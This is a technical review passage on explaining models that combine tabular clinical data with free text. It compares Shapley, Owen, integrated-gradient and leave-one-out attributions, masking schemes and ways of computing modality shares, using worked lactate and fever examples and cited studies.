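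Lundberg and Lee found that the regression needed fewer model calls than sampling for similar accuracy, because it estimates all scores together. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, give the usual number of sampled coalitions as 2d + 2,048, where d is the number of features, or 2,474 for the 213-feature record. In a small experiment, they found that relatively few coalitions approximated the exact values well.

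Zhao and colleagues also reduced the number of features. Their network for product reviews had 150 filters, each picking out one phrase of up to three words from a text of up to 1,000 words. They ran KernelSHAP on the filters' outputs and assigned each filter's score to the phrase it had picked out. This shortcut requires such filters, which most current language models lack.

### Owen values over a hierarchy of features

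Grouping features can reduce the computation needed for any model. The Owen value is a version of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which each group's features are added consecutively. The groups can form a hierarchy. In text, words can sit inside phrases and phrases inside sentences, and in a table, vital signs and blood tests can be two separate branches.

Suppose a model adds 3 to the logit only if lactate is raised and the note contains both "not" and "responding". In any order of adding these three features, the last one gets the whole 3, so ordinary Shapley values give 1 to each. If the two words are grouped, lactate can't be added between them, so it comes last in half of the allowed orders and gets 1.5, while each word gets 0.75. Lactate's value is still an average effect over orders, but it no longer depends on how many words the phrase contains.

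A binary hierarchy, which splits every group into two, needs far fewer coalitions. To score one feature, the software keeps the neighbouring branch at each level either wholly present or wholly absent. With 256 features split equally over eight levels, this leaves 43,692 distinct coalitions out of 2^256. The scores are exact for that hierarchy, but someone has to choose it, and a different one can change them.

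### When the table and the note state the same fact

A note can repeat a laboratory value that is also in the table. Let w now equal 1 if the note says that lactate is raised, and suppose the model needs to find this fact only once:

z = −3 + 3.5 max(a, w)

The logit is −3 if neither the table nor the note reports a raised lactate and 0.5 if either or both do. Deleting only the table value or only the word in the note leaves the logit at 0.5, because the other still reports the raised lactate, so leave-one-out gives 0 to both. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. The first input added raises the logit by 3.5 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 1.75.

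| Method | Original model: lactate, word | Duplicated fact: lactate, word |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3, 2.5 | 0, 0 |
| Each feature added alone | 1, 0.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Shapley values | 2, 1.5 | 1.75, 1.75 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 2.33, 1.83 | 1.17, 1.17 |

The two zeros are correct for single deletions, but they would mislead a clinician who took them to mean that the model ignores lactate. Deleting both copies lowers the predicted probability of death from 0.62 to 0.05. Covert and colleagues warn that leave-one-out can give near-zero scores to whole groups of correlated features that matter together. In clinical records, this would particularly affect results that doctors consider important enough to write in their notes. Leave-one-out would also understate the importance of inputs that aren't exact copies, such as a coma score and a written description of the patient's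 alertness, if the model could use either.

Shapley values avoid the zeros, but they depend on the number of copies. If the note mentions the raised lactate three times, and any one of the four copies (including the table's) is enough for the model, each copy gets 0.875. The table column's score is then half what it would be with a single mention, although the lactate and the prediction are the same. Removing the column and all the mentions together gives 3.5 however many copies there are, but this requires knowing which words repeat which column.

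Integrated gradients is undefined for this model with a zero baseline, because the straight path keeps a and w equal and the maximum has no gradient where its inputs tie. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes this problem for max(x₁, x₂). Software would still return scores, but they would depend on its rule for ties.

### Where Shapley values and integrated gradients differ

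On the original lactate model, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give 2 and 1.5. The two methods can differ when an interaction depends on a power of a feature. Let a be a continuous lactate measurement, scaled so that this patient has a = 1, and suppose the logit contains the term a²w. Shapley values use only inputs where each feature has its real or baseline value. Since a² equals a at both 0 and 1, a²w has the same Shapley values as aw, which are 1/2 for each feature.

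Integrated gradients also uses the values in between, where a and w both equal α. The slope for lactate is 2aw, or 2α², which averages 2/3, and the slope for the word is a², or α², which averages 1/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients always divides such a product in proportion to the exponents, and they prefer this to an equal split. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, while Shapley values give it half.

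Integrated gradients and Shapley values also differ for a sum raised to a power. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of (x₁ + x₂)³ with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, the same ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. If we split each feature's change into small steps and treat every step as its own feature, the Shapley values for a smooth model approach integrated gradients as the steps shrink.

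Shapley values guarantee that if the model's logit never falls as lactate rises, lactate's score never falls either, provided that everything else stays fixed. Integrated gradients lacks this guarantee. On a record with both table and text inputs, it also depends on how the model responds to half-present words, which affects even the 2/3 that it gives to lactate.

### Two definitions of an absent feature

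Instead of using a fixed stand-in such as 0, software can average the model's output over many patients. There are two ways to do this:

interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over all patients

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over patients with X_S = x_S

Here x_S is this patient's values for the features in S, X is another patient's record, and X_rest is the other patient's values for the absent features. The interventional definition takes the values of the absent features from any patient, while the conditional definition takes them only from patients who match this one on the features in S.

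Suppose systolic blood pressure is present with a value of 80 and mean pressure is absent. The interventional definition may fill in a mean of 95 from a healthier patient, an impossible combination because the mean can't exceed the systolic pressure. The conditional definition uses mean pressures from patients whose systolic pressure is also 80.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that interventional Shapley values equal the average of the values computed against each background patient separately. This makes them a counterpart of expected gradients, but it multiplies the number of model calls. With 100 background patients, the 2,474 coalitions that KernelSHAP samples would require 247,400 calls. Conditional values are difficult for a different reason, because they require estimating how the absent features depend on the present ones for every coalition.

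If all features are independent, the present ones carry no information about the absent ones, and the definitions agree. If columns are correlated, the definitions can disagree even for a linear model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with normally distributed inputs that average 0, and explains a case where all three equal 1. The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the conditional scores are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Knowing either of the correlated inputs raises the expected value of the other, so the conditional scores divide the credit between them.

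The disagreement is greatest when one feature copies another. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) analyses a model that uses one feature and ignores an exact copy of it. As a clinical example, suppose one patient in ten has raised lactate in the table (a = 1), and the note always mentions it (w = 1). One model uses only the table, with logit z = −3 + 3.5a. Another uses either source, with z = −3 + 3.5 max(a, w). Both models give a patient with raised lactate a logit 3.15 above the average.

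| Model | Interventional: table, note | Conditional: table, note |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the table | 3.15, 0 | 1.575, 1.575 |
| Accepts either source | 1.575, 1.575 | 1.575, 1.575 |

Both models produce the same logit for every patient in the data, so the conditional scores can't distinguish them. The interventional scores differ only because they are computed using the models' outputs on records where the table and the note contradict each other, and the data contain no such records.

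### True to the model or true to the data

In SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee defined the scores conditionally but simplified the calculation by assuming independent features, which made the computed values interventional. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional definition is the right one and that attempts to improve the approximation are mistaken. They distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The entered numbers cause the output regardless of how the patient's characteristics affect one another, so an explanation of the algorithm should be computed by changing some of the numbers and leaving the rest as they usually are.

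The main advantage of the interventional definition is that an input the model doesn't use always gets a score of zero. Chen and colleagues consider this the right choice for an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weak evidence for the definition because the test favoured it from the start. In a linear model, the interventional score is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its average.

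The main disadvantage of interventional scores is that they use impossible records. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out that these scores depend on the model's output for inputs outside the data distribution. Training does little to constrain that output. A model might behave erratically when the table shows a normal lactate and the note mentions a raised one, and this would affect the explanation for a patient whose table and note agree.

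Conditional scores avoid such records. Covert and colleagues also show that conditional averaging is the only way to remove features that is consistent with both the laws of probability and the data distribution. The remaining features then provide information about the removed ones. This suits a researcher who wants to learn about a disease rather than about one model. Chen and colleagues tested this use with the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. But interventional scores did about as well when they used a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while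 calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

The drawback is that features that are not inputs to the model can receive credit. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received conditional credit because it correlates with the inputs. They see this as a possible way to detect that a model depends on a sensitive characteristic through other features. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it a danger, since an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses a feature its developers excluded.

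Conditional scores are also fragile when few patients match. Sundararajan and Najmi computed them for a linear model that used only three of the ten features in data on 442 people with diabetes. The seven unused features also received nonzero scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Once every value is unique, matching on any single feature leaves only the patient in question, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over similar patients reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients must be. Matching is even harder with notes, because a few words can single out one patient.

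*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between interventional and conditional scores "a source of controversy". TreeSHAP offers an interventional version and one that approximates conditional averages from the splits in the trees. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, because interventional scores are "true to the model" and conditional scores are "true to the data". If faithfulness means matching what the model computed, the interventional definition fits better, because it can show that a model ignores the note. For records that combine a table and a note, the strength of this argument depends on how well the model handles tables and notes that contradict each other.

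## How table cells and words are masked together

When a table cell is absent from a coalition, the SHAP software usually fills it with values from other records and averages the results. It replaces an absent word with a mask token. For example, a patient's temperature of 39.4 might become 36.8, while the word "febrile" would be masked. Many of the problems with mixed records arise because the sampled temperature still describes a patient but the mask token does not.

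### A serialised table masked as prose

Once serialisation has turned a table into a string, software designed for text can't distinguish its cells from words. SHAP's standard text masker, which builds the altered inputs, treats every token as a separate feature. In Burton and Al Moubayed's example, a pet's record lists the breed as Cocker Spaniel. The masker can keep "Cocker" and mask "Spaniel", or mask the colon after a column name.

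Masking can change numbers completely. To save computation, the software calculates Owen values over groups of neighbouring tokens, and these groups can cross from one column into the next. In a film's record, one group ran from the runtime of 98 minutes into the rating of 6.8. Removing it left only the last digit of the rating, in the runtime's place, so the model received a record of an 8-minute film with no rating.

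The text masker also gives credit to column names and separators, although these are the same in every record and can't explain why the model scores one film higher than another. Burton (2024), in *Natural Language and Multimodal Text-Tabular Explanations using Large Language Models and SHAP*, measured this credit on nine datasets. On four, the column names and separators received more total credit than the table's values. For Airbnb listings, which had 35 table columns, they received more than either the table's values or the text. Fields with important values tended to have important names, but a field's length did not predict how much credit its name got.

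These scores may still describe the model's behaviour correctly, since a language model could well respond differently to "98" without the word "Runtime". But they are based on comparing the real record with one without its column names, which the model would never receive in normal use.

### Masking first and assembling the input afterwards

Burton and Al Moubayed's masker works on the record before it is converted into model input. Each table cell and each token of the free text is a separate feature, but column names and separators are not features. For a given coalition, the masker replaces absent text tokens with the mask token. It then makes 100 copies of the record and fills the absent cells in each copy with values from a different background record from the training data. A separate function then converts the copies into the form the model needs, such as a string for a serialised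 model or separate inputs for the two halves of an ensemble. The value of the coalition is the average prediction over the 100 copies.

Because the conversion comes last, the same masker works for any way of combining tables and text. In each copy, the values that replace the masked cells all come from one real record, so they are consistent with each other but may not be consistent with the remaining cells or the text.

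The masker also builds a new hierarchy for the Owen values. It groups table columns by correlation and text tokens by position, then joins the two branches only at the top, so no smaller group mixes cells with words. As a result, when the software scores a word, the table comes entirely from this patient or entirely from another, and when it scores a cell, the note is either complete or fully masked.

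### How much the rankings changed

In 2023, Burton and Al Moubayed used the masker to compare explanations across nine datasets from Shi and colleagues, including ones on film genres, fake job adverts and crowdfunding projects. They fine-tuned four language models from the BERT family and combined table and text in five ways: three weighted ensembles (with a text-model weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75), a stacked ensemble, and serialisation. They explained 100 test records per dataset. They also explained the serialised models with the old text masker, which brought the total to 216 experiments. They excluded 17 of these because the models performed notably worse than others on the same data.

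For each record, they added up the token scores within each field, ignored the sign of the total, and ranked the fields. Kendall's correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.7 means that 85% of pairs are in the same order, and 0.25 means that 62.5% are, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

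| What differed between the two rankings | Mean Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| Language model | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Text weight in the ensemble, 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Stacked or weighted ensemble | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| Serialisation or weighted ensemble | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Old or new masker, same serialised model | 0.46 |
| Serialisation or stacked ensemble | 0.25 |

The rankings therefore depended more on the combination method than on the language model. However, some of the agreement between language models arises because the ensembles use boosted trees for the table, whichever language model processes the text.

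The figure of 0.25 is also less precise than it looks. Its standard deviation across records is 0.43, and after the exclusions it covers only six of the nine datasets. One of the six has a single table column and a single text field, so each of its records can only have a correlation of 1 or −1 unless there are ties.

A second experiment tested whether explanations stay the same when a model is retrained. Burton and Al Moubayed trained DistilRoBERTa four times on serialised job adverts, changing only the random seed, and explained the same 1,000 adverts each time. For each pair of trained models, they used a linear classifier to predict which model a set of attribution scores came from. The consistency score is 1 if the classifier performs at chance and 0 if it is always right. The new masker scored 0.853 and the old one 0.659. If the classifier never did worse than chance, these scores correspond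 to average accuracies of about 57% and 67%.

This is encouraging, but it covers only one dataset and one language model. Consistency also doesn't establish faithfulness, because a method that returned the same scores whatever the model computed would be perfectly consistent. A faithful method should reveal any real differences between retrained models.

### Unfaithful explanations or different models

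When two rankings disagree, the explanations may be at fault, or the models may really use different features. The weighted ensembles are a case where the answer is known. Their prediction is

p = (1 − w) × (table prediction) + w × (text prediction)

The Shapley and Owen values for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's values. Raising the text model's weight w from 0.25 to 0.75 must therefore triple every word's score and cut every cell's score to a third. The rankings should change, so the correlation of 0.69 between these two ensembles is not evidence of unfaithfulness.

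Serialised models and stacked ensembles differ more in which fields are most important. On the film data, where the task was to recognise dramas, the serialised BERT model reached an AUROC of 0.828 and the stacked ensemble 0.822. Burton reports that the film's description was the most important field for the serialised model, whereas runtime ranked first for the stacked ensemble and the description was not in its top five. Shi and colleagues likewise observed in 2021 that models with stronger text components often relied more on text fields.

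The old and new maskers explained the same serialised model, so the difference between their scores (a correlation of 0.46) must come from the explanation method. Both sets of scores could still be correct, because one masker compares a cell with a blank and the other compares it with values from other records. But a reader can't interpret the ranking without knowing how the software masked the record.

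Much of the gap between serialisation and stacking is probably due to their use of different models, though masking may contribute. A language model and a set of decision trees may give very different predictions for the same unrealistic record, even if their predictions for real records are similar.

### Bonnier's sampling algorithm

Bonnier (2025), in *Error Detection for Multimodal Classification*, explains the probability that a classifier has made a mistake instead of explaining its prediction. A random forest learns to recognise likely mistakes from the classifier's final embeddings and output probabilities, using validation records with known answers. The algorithm then calculates how much each feature adds to the predicted probability of error. To score feature j, it repeats these steps:

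1. Draw a random record from the validation data.
2. Choose a random subset of the other table columns and a random subset of the other words.
3. Copy the record to be explained. In the copy, replace the chosen cells with the drawn record's values, and mask each chosen word unless it also appears in the drawn record.
4. Make a second copy of this altered record and replace feature j by the same rule.
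5. Run both copies through the classifier and the forest, and subtract the second error probability from the first.

The score is the average difference. With 100 repetitions, the earlier record with 213 features would need 42,600 model runs. Bonnier checks the scores every ten repetitions and stops when the largest change is below 0.01.

The exception for shared words in step 3 treats words more like table cells. If "patient" appears in 90% of validation notes, it stays in place nine times out of ten and can get credit only the remaining time. Similarly, a cell gets no credit when the drawn record has the same value. Comparing both text and table with other records reduces the credit a routine note gets simply for being present. However, the rule ignores context, so if the drawn note contains "no fever", the word "fever" stays in place for a patient who has one.

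Bonnier calls the result an approximation of Shapley values but doesn't specify how to draw the random subsets. Shapley values require subsets drawn according to a random order of all the features. If the software instead included each feature independently with probability 1/2, the average would approach a Banzhaf value.

In one of Bonnier's examples, a customer gave a piece of clothing five stars and the classifier predicted four. The forest estimated a 71% probability of error. Features that raised this estimate included the customer's age, 26, and the words "strange" and "but" from the review, which criticised the colour and praised the garment.

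Bonnier checked the scores against a KernelSHAP regression and found a correlation of 0.84 for this review and 0.68 for a wine description. The regression used the same masked records, so the comparison can't detect distortions caused by the masking. Bonnier acknowledges that inserting mask tokens doesn't reflect natural variation in language and may make the attributions less accurate.

The scores are also only as useful as the error predictor. On pet adoption data, its AUROC was about 0.6, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would describe a predictor only slightly better than guessing.

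### A normal temperature beside "febrile"

Both methods can produce contradictory records. Suppose a patient's temperature is 39.4 °C and the note contains the word "febrile". If a coalition includes the word but not the temperature, the software may fill in 36.8 °C from another patient. The model's output for such a record is largely arbitrary if the training data contain few similar cases. Real records occasionally look like this, for example when a fever has subsided since the nurse wrote the note.

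An invented example shows how this affects the scores. Suppose the logit is −3 when the temperature is normal and the word masked, −2 when the temperature is high and the word masked, and −1 when both signs are present. The Shapley values then depend on the logit for the contradictory record:

| Logit for normal temperature with "febrile" | Score for temperature | Score for "febrile" |
|---|---|---|
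| −3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

Three models could agree on every consistent record and still give these different logits for the contradictory one. Most of the credit goes to the temperature in the first model, and all of it goes to the word in the third. The scores accurately describe how each model responds to the altered records, but a clinician would probably think they describe how it handles real patients.

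The reverse coalition is less of a problem, because a temperature of 39.4 doesn't contradict a masked word. But masking only part of a phrase can still create a contradiction. If the note reads "no fever" and the software masks only "no", the remaining "fever" contradicts a normal temperature in the table.

Burton and Al Moubayed's hierarchy makes such combinations common. Half the weight in each cell's score comes from comparisons that keep the complete note, each including a record where at least that cell comes from another patient. They did not measure how often the sampled cells contradicted the text.

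### Serialised tables in large language models

Generative language models have no mask token, so researchers who explain them need another way to remove a field. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) deletes the whole field, including its name. They point out that masking single tokens could turn an age of 50 into 0. Their method measures how similar the model's class probabilities on shortened records are to those on the full record. A field's score is the average similarity when the field is present minus the average when it is absent.

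This keeps the remaining numbers intact, but a prompt with only a few fields is unlike the complete rows used to fine-tune the model. The method also shifts the scores so that the lowest is zero and rescales them to sum to one. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores whether a field raised or lowered a risk, and the lowest-ranked field always gets zero, even if it matters.

Another option is to replace an absent value with "unknown". Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, warn that this can bias the model, which may overestimate the risk of a disease just because some information is missing. They instead fill the gaps from a reference record of average or most common values. They then add the scores to build a new probability, so their explanation applies to that estimate and not to the answer the model would have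 given directly.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) took stand-in values from five cluster centres that summarised the data. This reduced the number of model calls to about 440 per loan application, but a cluster centre is an average and may not resemble any real applicant. They compared the feature rankings of four language models with those of LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. The average Kendall correlation was 0.04 for predicting bankruptcy, 0.15 for loan repayment and −0.19 for expiring licences.

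This does not show that the language models' explanations were unfaithful. The models received no training examples for these tasks, and their average AUROC was only between 0.53 and 0.64, so there is little reason to expect them to use the same features as a trained LightGBM. For the same reason, Chaudhary and colleagues have weak justification for treating another boosted-tree model's explanation as a stand-in for the truth about tabular data.

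### Remedies for unrealistic inputs

One remedy is to mask random cells and words during training, replacing them with fixed placeholders so that the model learns to predict without them. With enough data and a suitable loss function, its output for a partly masked record approaches the average risk among patients who match on the visible features. The software would then no longer replace a high temperature with a normal one when masking it. However, this training changes the model, so if a hospital already uses a model trained without masking, an explanation of the retrained version may not be faithful to the one in use.

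Some clinical models can be masked with a placeholder they were trained on. Rugolon, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis*, trained networks on the laboratory results, prescriptions, diagnoses and notes of cancer patients in Stockholm, entering −1 for any laboratory test a patient did not have in a given month. To check their SHAP scores, they masked each modality with its own placeholder for missing data. In three of the four patient groups, masking the highest-ranked features first changed the output faster than masking the lowest-ranked first, but the difference was not clear in the breast cancer group. A placeholder like −1 avoids inventing a normal result, but it isn't neutral, since doctors may have skipped the test because the patient seemed well.

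Sampling from similar records leaves the model unchanged. To replace the temperature of a patient whose note says "febrile", the software would draw temperatures only from other patients with febrile notes, most of which would be high. This removes most contradictions, but it has the same disadvantages as the conditional definition of absence. Inputs that the model ignores can receive credit, and there can be too few matching patients.

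Masking whole phrases prevents contradictions within the text. If "no fever" is removed as a unit, the software never gives the model "fever" alone, and it has fewer features to score. However, someone has to define the phrases, and the words within them no longer get individual scores. The text can also still contradict the table, as when "no fever" remains beside a high temperature sampled to replace the original reading.

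Grouping across modalities would solve that problem. The software could mask the temperature and every mention of fever together to get a joint score for the fever, though that score can't show whether the model relied on the recorded temperature or the note. Nan and colleagues do something similar for unstructured text. They ask a language model to list aspects of a case that don't overlap and summarise what the text says about each. Each summary counts as one feature, so repeated facts should end up in the same feature. But the credit then goes to a generated summary and not to the words in the original document.

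## Dividing credit between the table and the text

Once every cell and word has a score, developers often add up the scores to report how much of a prediction came from the table and how much from the text. Each modality's fraction of the total is its modality share. A hospital might stop giving clinical notes to the model because their share is low, but the same scores can produce very different shares depending on how developers add them.

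### Three ways to add up the same scores

Suppose a record has one table column with a score of 0.4 and a ten-word note whose words alternate between +0.1 and −0.1.

| Way of adding up | Table | Text | Text's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sum | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.4 | 1.0 | 71% |
| Mean absolute value | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% |

The net sum shows how far each modality as a whole moved the logit. Here the words' attributions cancel out, so the note as a whole did not move it. The absolute sum measures how much the individual features moved the logit in either direction, and the mean absolute value compares a typical word with a typical column. All three shares are correct, but readers need to know the formula to interpret any of them.

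Net sums don't always convert to meaningful percentages. If the table contributes +0.4 and the text −0.3, the total is 0.1, so the shares are 400% and −300%. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) omits percentages for any model with a negative modality score.

Absolute sums depend on how finely the software divides the text. Scoring the ten words as five two-word phrases would cut the text's share from 71% to 0%, because each phrase contains a +0.1 and a −0.1, which cancel. Estimation errors also add up. If a 200-word note has no effect but each word's estimate is off by 0.01, the text's absolute sum is 2 and its share is 83%. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) warns that many small scores can make a modality look too important, and reports the average per feature as well. But averaging can make a modality look too unimportant. Adding 90 irrelevant words to the ten-word note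 would cut its share from 20% to about 2%.

### Word scores and column scores from different methods

Shares make even less sense when the scores come from different methods. In *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted deaths among intensive-care patients from admission notes and 52 clinical variables. Like Lyu and colleagues, they scored the words with integrated gradients and the table columns with Shapley values. They ranked the top 20 words and the top 20 columns in separate lists, and "failure" and "pain" were the highest-ranked words.

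The scores in the two lists aren't comparable, because integrated gradients measures the words against a stand-in text, while the Shapley values measure the columns against the average prediction. The researchers also dropped numbers, very short tokens and common words such as "with" from the word list, so the list no longer accounts for the note's whole effect. Their model splits each note into chunks and uses the highest prediction from any chunk, so a word in another chunk can have a high score without affecting the patient's final prediction.

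Gao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the notes contributed much less than the clinical variables. They cite a supplementary chart of proportions but don't explain in the article how they calculated them. Their accuracy results suggest a smaller gap. The AUROC was 0.701 with notes alone, 0.790 with the table alone and 0.838 with both. In a Shapley calculation with the notes and the table as the two players, and an AUROC of 0.5 for having neither, the notes get 37% of the improvement over guessing.

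This calculation follows common practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) says that multimodal Shapley values typically divide up predictive performance. However, the three AUROCs come from three separately trained models, so they indicate how useful the notes are as data but not how much the combined model used them. *Lluna* (2026) avoids this problem by running one fixed model on every subset of modalities.

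### A 5% share for discharge summaries

Falcone, Forestiero and colleagues (2026) scored both modalities with SHAP in *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data*, and the feature derived from the notes got 5% of the total. A language model turned up to 512 tokens of each note into an embedding, which a second network compressed. A clustering algorithm then assigned the note to one of four groups. The final model, a random forest, received the table and, from the notes, only this group label.

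The 5% is therefore the share of credit given to a four-way label, which leaves out most of what distinguishes one patient's note from another's. One of the four groups had no consistent clinical theme, and death rates across the groups ranged only from 4.4% to 8.1%. Adding the label raised the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.940, but the researchers added several severity scores at the same time, so the improvement doesn't show what the notes contributed.

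The notes also wouldn't have been available in time for many of the predictions. All the notes were discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, while the model predicted death in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. When a patient died in hospital, the summary was written after the death the model was supposed to predict. A summary could help predict deaths after discharge, but the study combines the two outcomes. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that their design is retrospective and isn't early prediction, although their abstract calls the texts "admission notes". Even if the 5% were perfectly faithful, a hospital couldn't learn from it how much notes written during the stay would contribute.

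### Features or whole modalities as players

To compare models that combine images and text, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, computed a Shapley value for every text token and image patch, added up the absolute values in each modality, and divided each sum by the total. They ignored the signs because they wanted to know whether a model used a token, regardless of whether the token raised or lowered the prediction. To keep the number of features similar, they cut the image into roughly as many patches as there were tokens, usually 16. The number of features in a table can't be adjusted this way, since a table of 13 measurements has 13 features however long the note is.

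Parcalabescu and Frank also wanted a measure that works for wrong predictions. Earlier researchers often measured an image's importance by how much accuracy fell without it. If the model is wrong both with and without the image, accuracy doesn't fall, even if the image caused the error. Among the models they tested in 2022, CLIP used the two modalities about equally, LXMERT relied more on images, and the ALBEF models relied more on text. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) applied the same formula to models that combine audio and text.

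If each modality is a single player, its share does not depend on the number of features. A table and a text then form only four coalitions. In the lactate example, the table gets 2 and the text 1.5, or 57% and 43%. The choice of players matters more when the note mentions the raised lactate three times and the model needs only one of the four copies, counting the one in the table. If each copy is a separate player, each gets 0.875 and the text's share is 75%, whereas with one player per modality the text's share is 50% however often the note repeats the result. Burton and Al Moubayed's masker also gives 50% if the scores are added with their signs, because its hierarchy joins the table and the text only at the top.

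In *What are you looking at?*, Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025) used a form of leave-one-out instead. They masked one word, table cell or image patch at a time, recorded the absolute change in the model's output, and added up the changes for each modality. They then averaged these sums over patients and divided each modality's average by the total. They tested images with text and images with tables, but not tables with text.

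The share of credit assigned to each input varied greatly between models trained on the same data. For patients with head and neck cancer, the scan received 65% of the credit in one network, with the other 35% going to a table of nine patient characteristics, but the scan received 0% in another network. The second network, which appeared not to use the scan, scored 0.605 at ranking patients by time to relapse, where guessing gives 0.5. A network with the same type of image encoder scored 0.678 using scans alone. The 0% share therefore showed that the combined model was failing to use its better source of information.

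A modality can get a share of zero even when the model uses it, because leave-one-out can give zero to a fact that both modalities report. The size of the masked parts also affects the share. Gapp and colleagues warn that masking very small patches would underestimate the image's contribution, and they had to mask an eighth of the scan at a time to hide enough of a tumour.

### LEMON's shares for chest X-rays

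Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, estimate feature scores and modality shares with a single regression. Like LIME, LEMON fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on randomly masked records. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

weighted squared error + λ(1 − ρ) Σ_m τ_m ‖β_m‖₂ + λρ Σ_j |β_j|

Here β_j is the coefficient of feature j, and ‖β_m‖₂ is the L2 norm of all the coefficients in modality m. Penalizing this norm can set a whole modality to zero, while penalizing each β_j removes single features from the modalities that remain. This combination is called a sparse group lasso. The setting λ controls the overall strength of the penalties, ρ divides it between them, and τ_m adjusts for differences between modalities, including their number of features.

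LEMON needs far fewer model calls than MM-SHAP, about 2,700 per explanation compared with 96,000 when explaining CLIP's answers to questions about images. Its results vary somewhat between runs, with an average rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.72 for MM-SHAP.

Qin and colleagues also applied LEMON to a clinical model that uses a chest X-ray, a short text giving the reason for the examination, and vital signs. The average shares were 0.68 for the image, 0.26 for the text and 0.06 for the vital signs. These are fractions of the summed absolute coefficients, so they depend on how the software divides each modality into features.

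The averages cover only 24 cases, each pairing one X-ray study with one finding, and the shares differed widely between findings. The image's share was 0.83 for fluid around the lungs. For the three cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema), the published averages imply that the text's share was roughly two thirds. In one of these cases, the text mentioned oedema.

Qin and colleagues checked the explanations by comparing the highlighted parts of the image with areas radiologists had marked. In 23 of the 24 cases, at least one of the top eight regions overlapped a marked area. This comparison measures only plausibility, because the model could have used other parts of the image. It also can't confirm the 0.68, since the marks show where a finding is visible, not how much the image mattered relative to the text. The researchers had no comparable annotations for the text or vital signs.

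The regression could also partly explain the low share for vital signs. If the text and the vital signs contain the same information, the penalty may keep one and drop the other. The formula is also linear, so it has no term for an effect that requires both.

### Measuring interaction

The interaction between a table and a text is the part of their joint effect that remains after subtracting the effect of each alone:

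interaction = f(both) − f(table) − f(text) + f(neither)

Here f(table) is the logit when the note is masked, and f(text) is the logit when the table is masked. In the lactate example, the interaction is 0.5 − (−2) − (−2.5) + (−3) = 2, which equals the coefficient of the term aw.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports a separate effect for each modality and a joint effect for models that combine images and text. Applied to the lactate example, this approach gives 1 to the table, 0.5 to the text and 2 to the two together. The numbers still sum to 3.5, without a rule for dividing the 2 between the table and the text.

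Interactions can also be negative. When the table and the note each report the same raised lactate and either alone has the same effect as both, the interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 3 = −3.5. The interaction also depends on the output scale. An additive model has an interaction of zero on the logit scale, but usually not on the probability scale. In the additive version of the lactate example, where the patient with both signs has a probability of 0.182, the interaction on the probability scale is about 0.03.

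### The case against explaining each modality separately

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that researchers should stop relying on separate explanations for each modality because they misrepresent models that combine modalities. In the main example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinical note. One method highlights the lungs and another highlights the word "cough". Both explanations look sensible, but the model may have relied only on the word. Agarwal argues that neither explanation could reveal this, so a clinician might wrongly believe that the X-ray supported the diagnosis.

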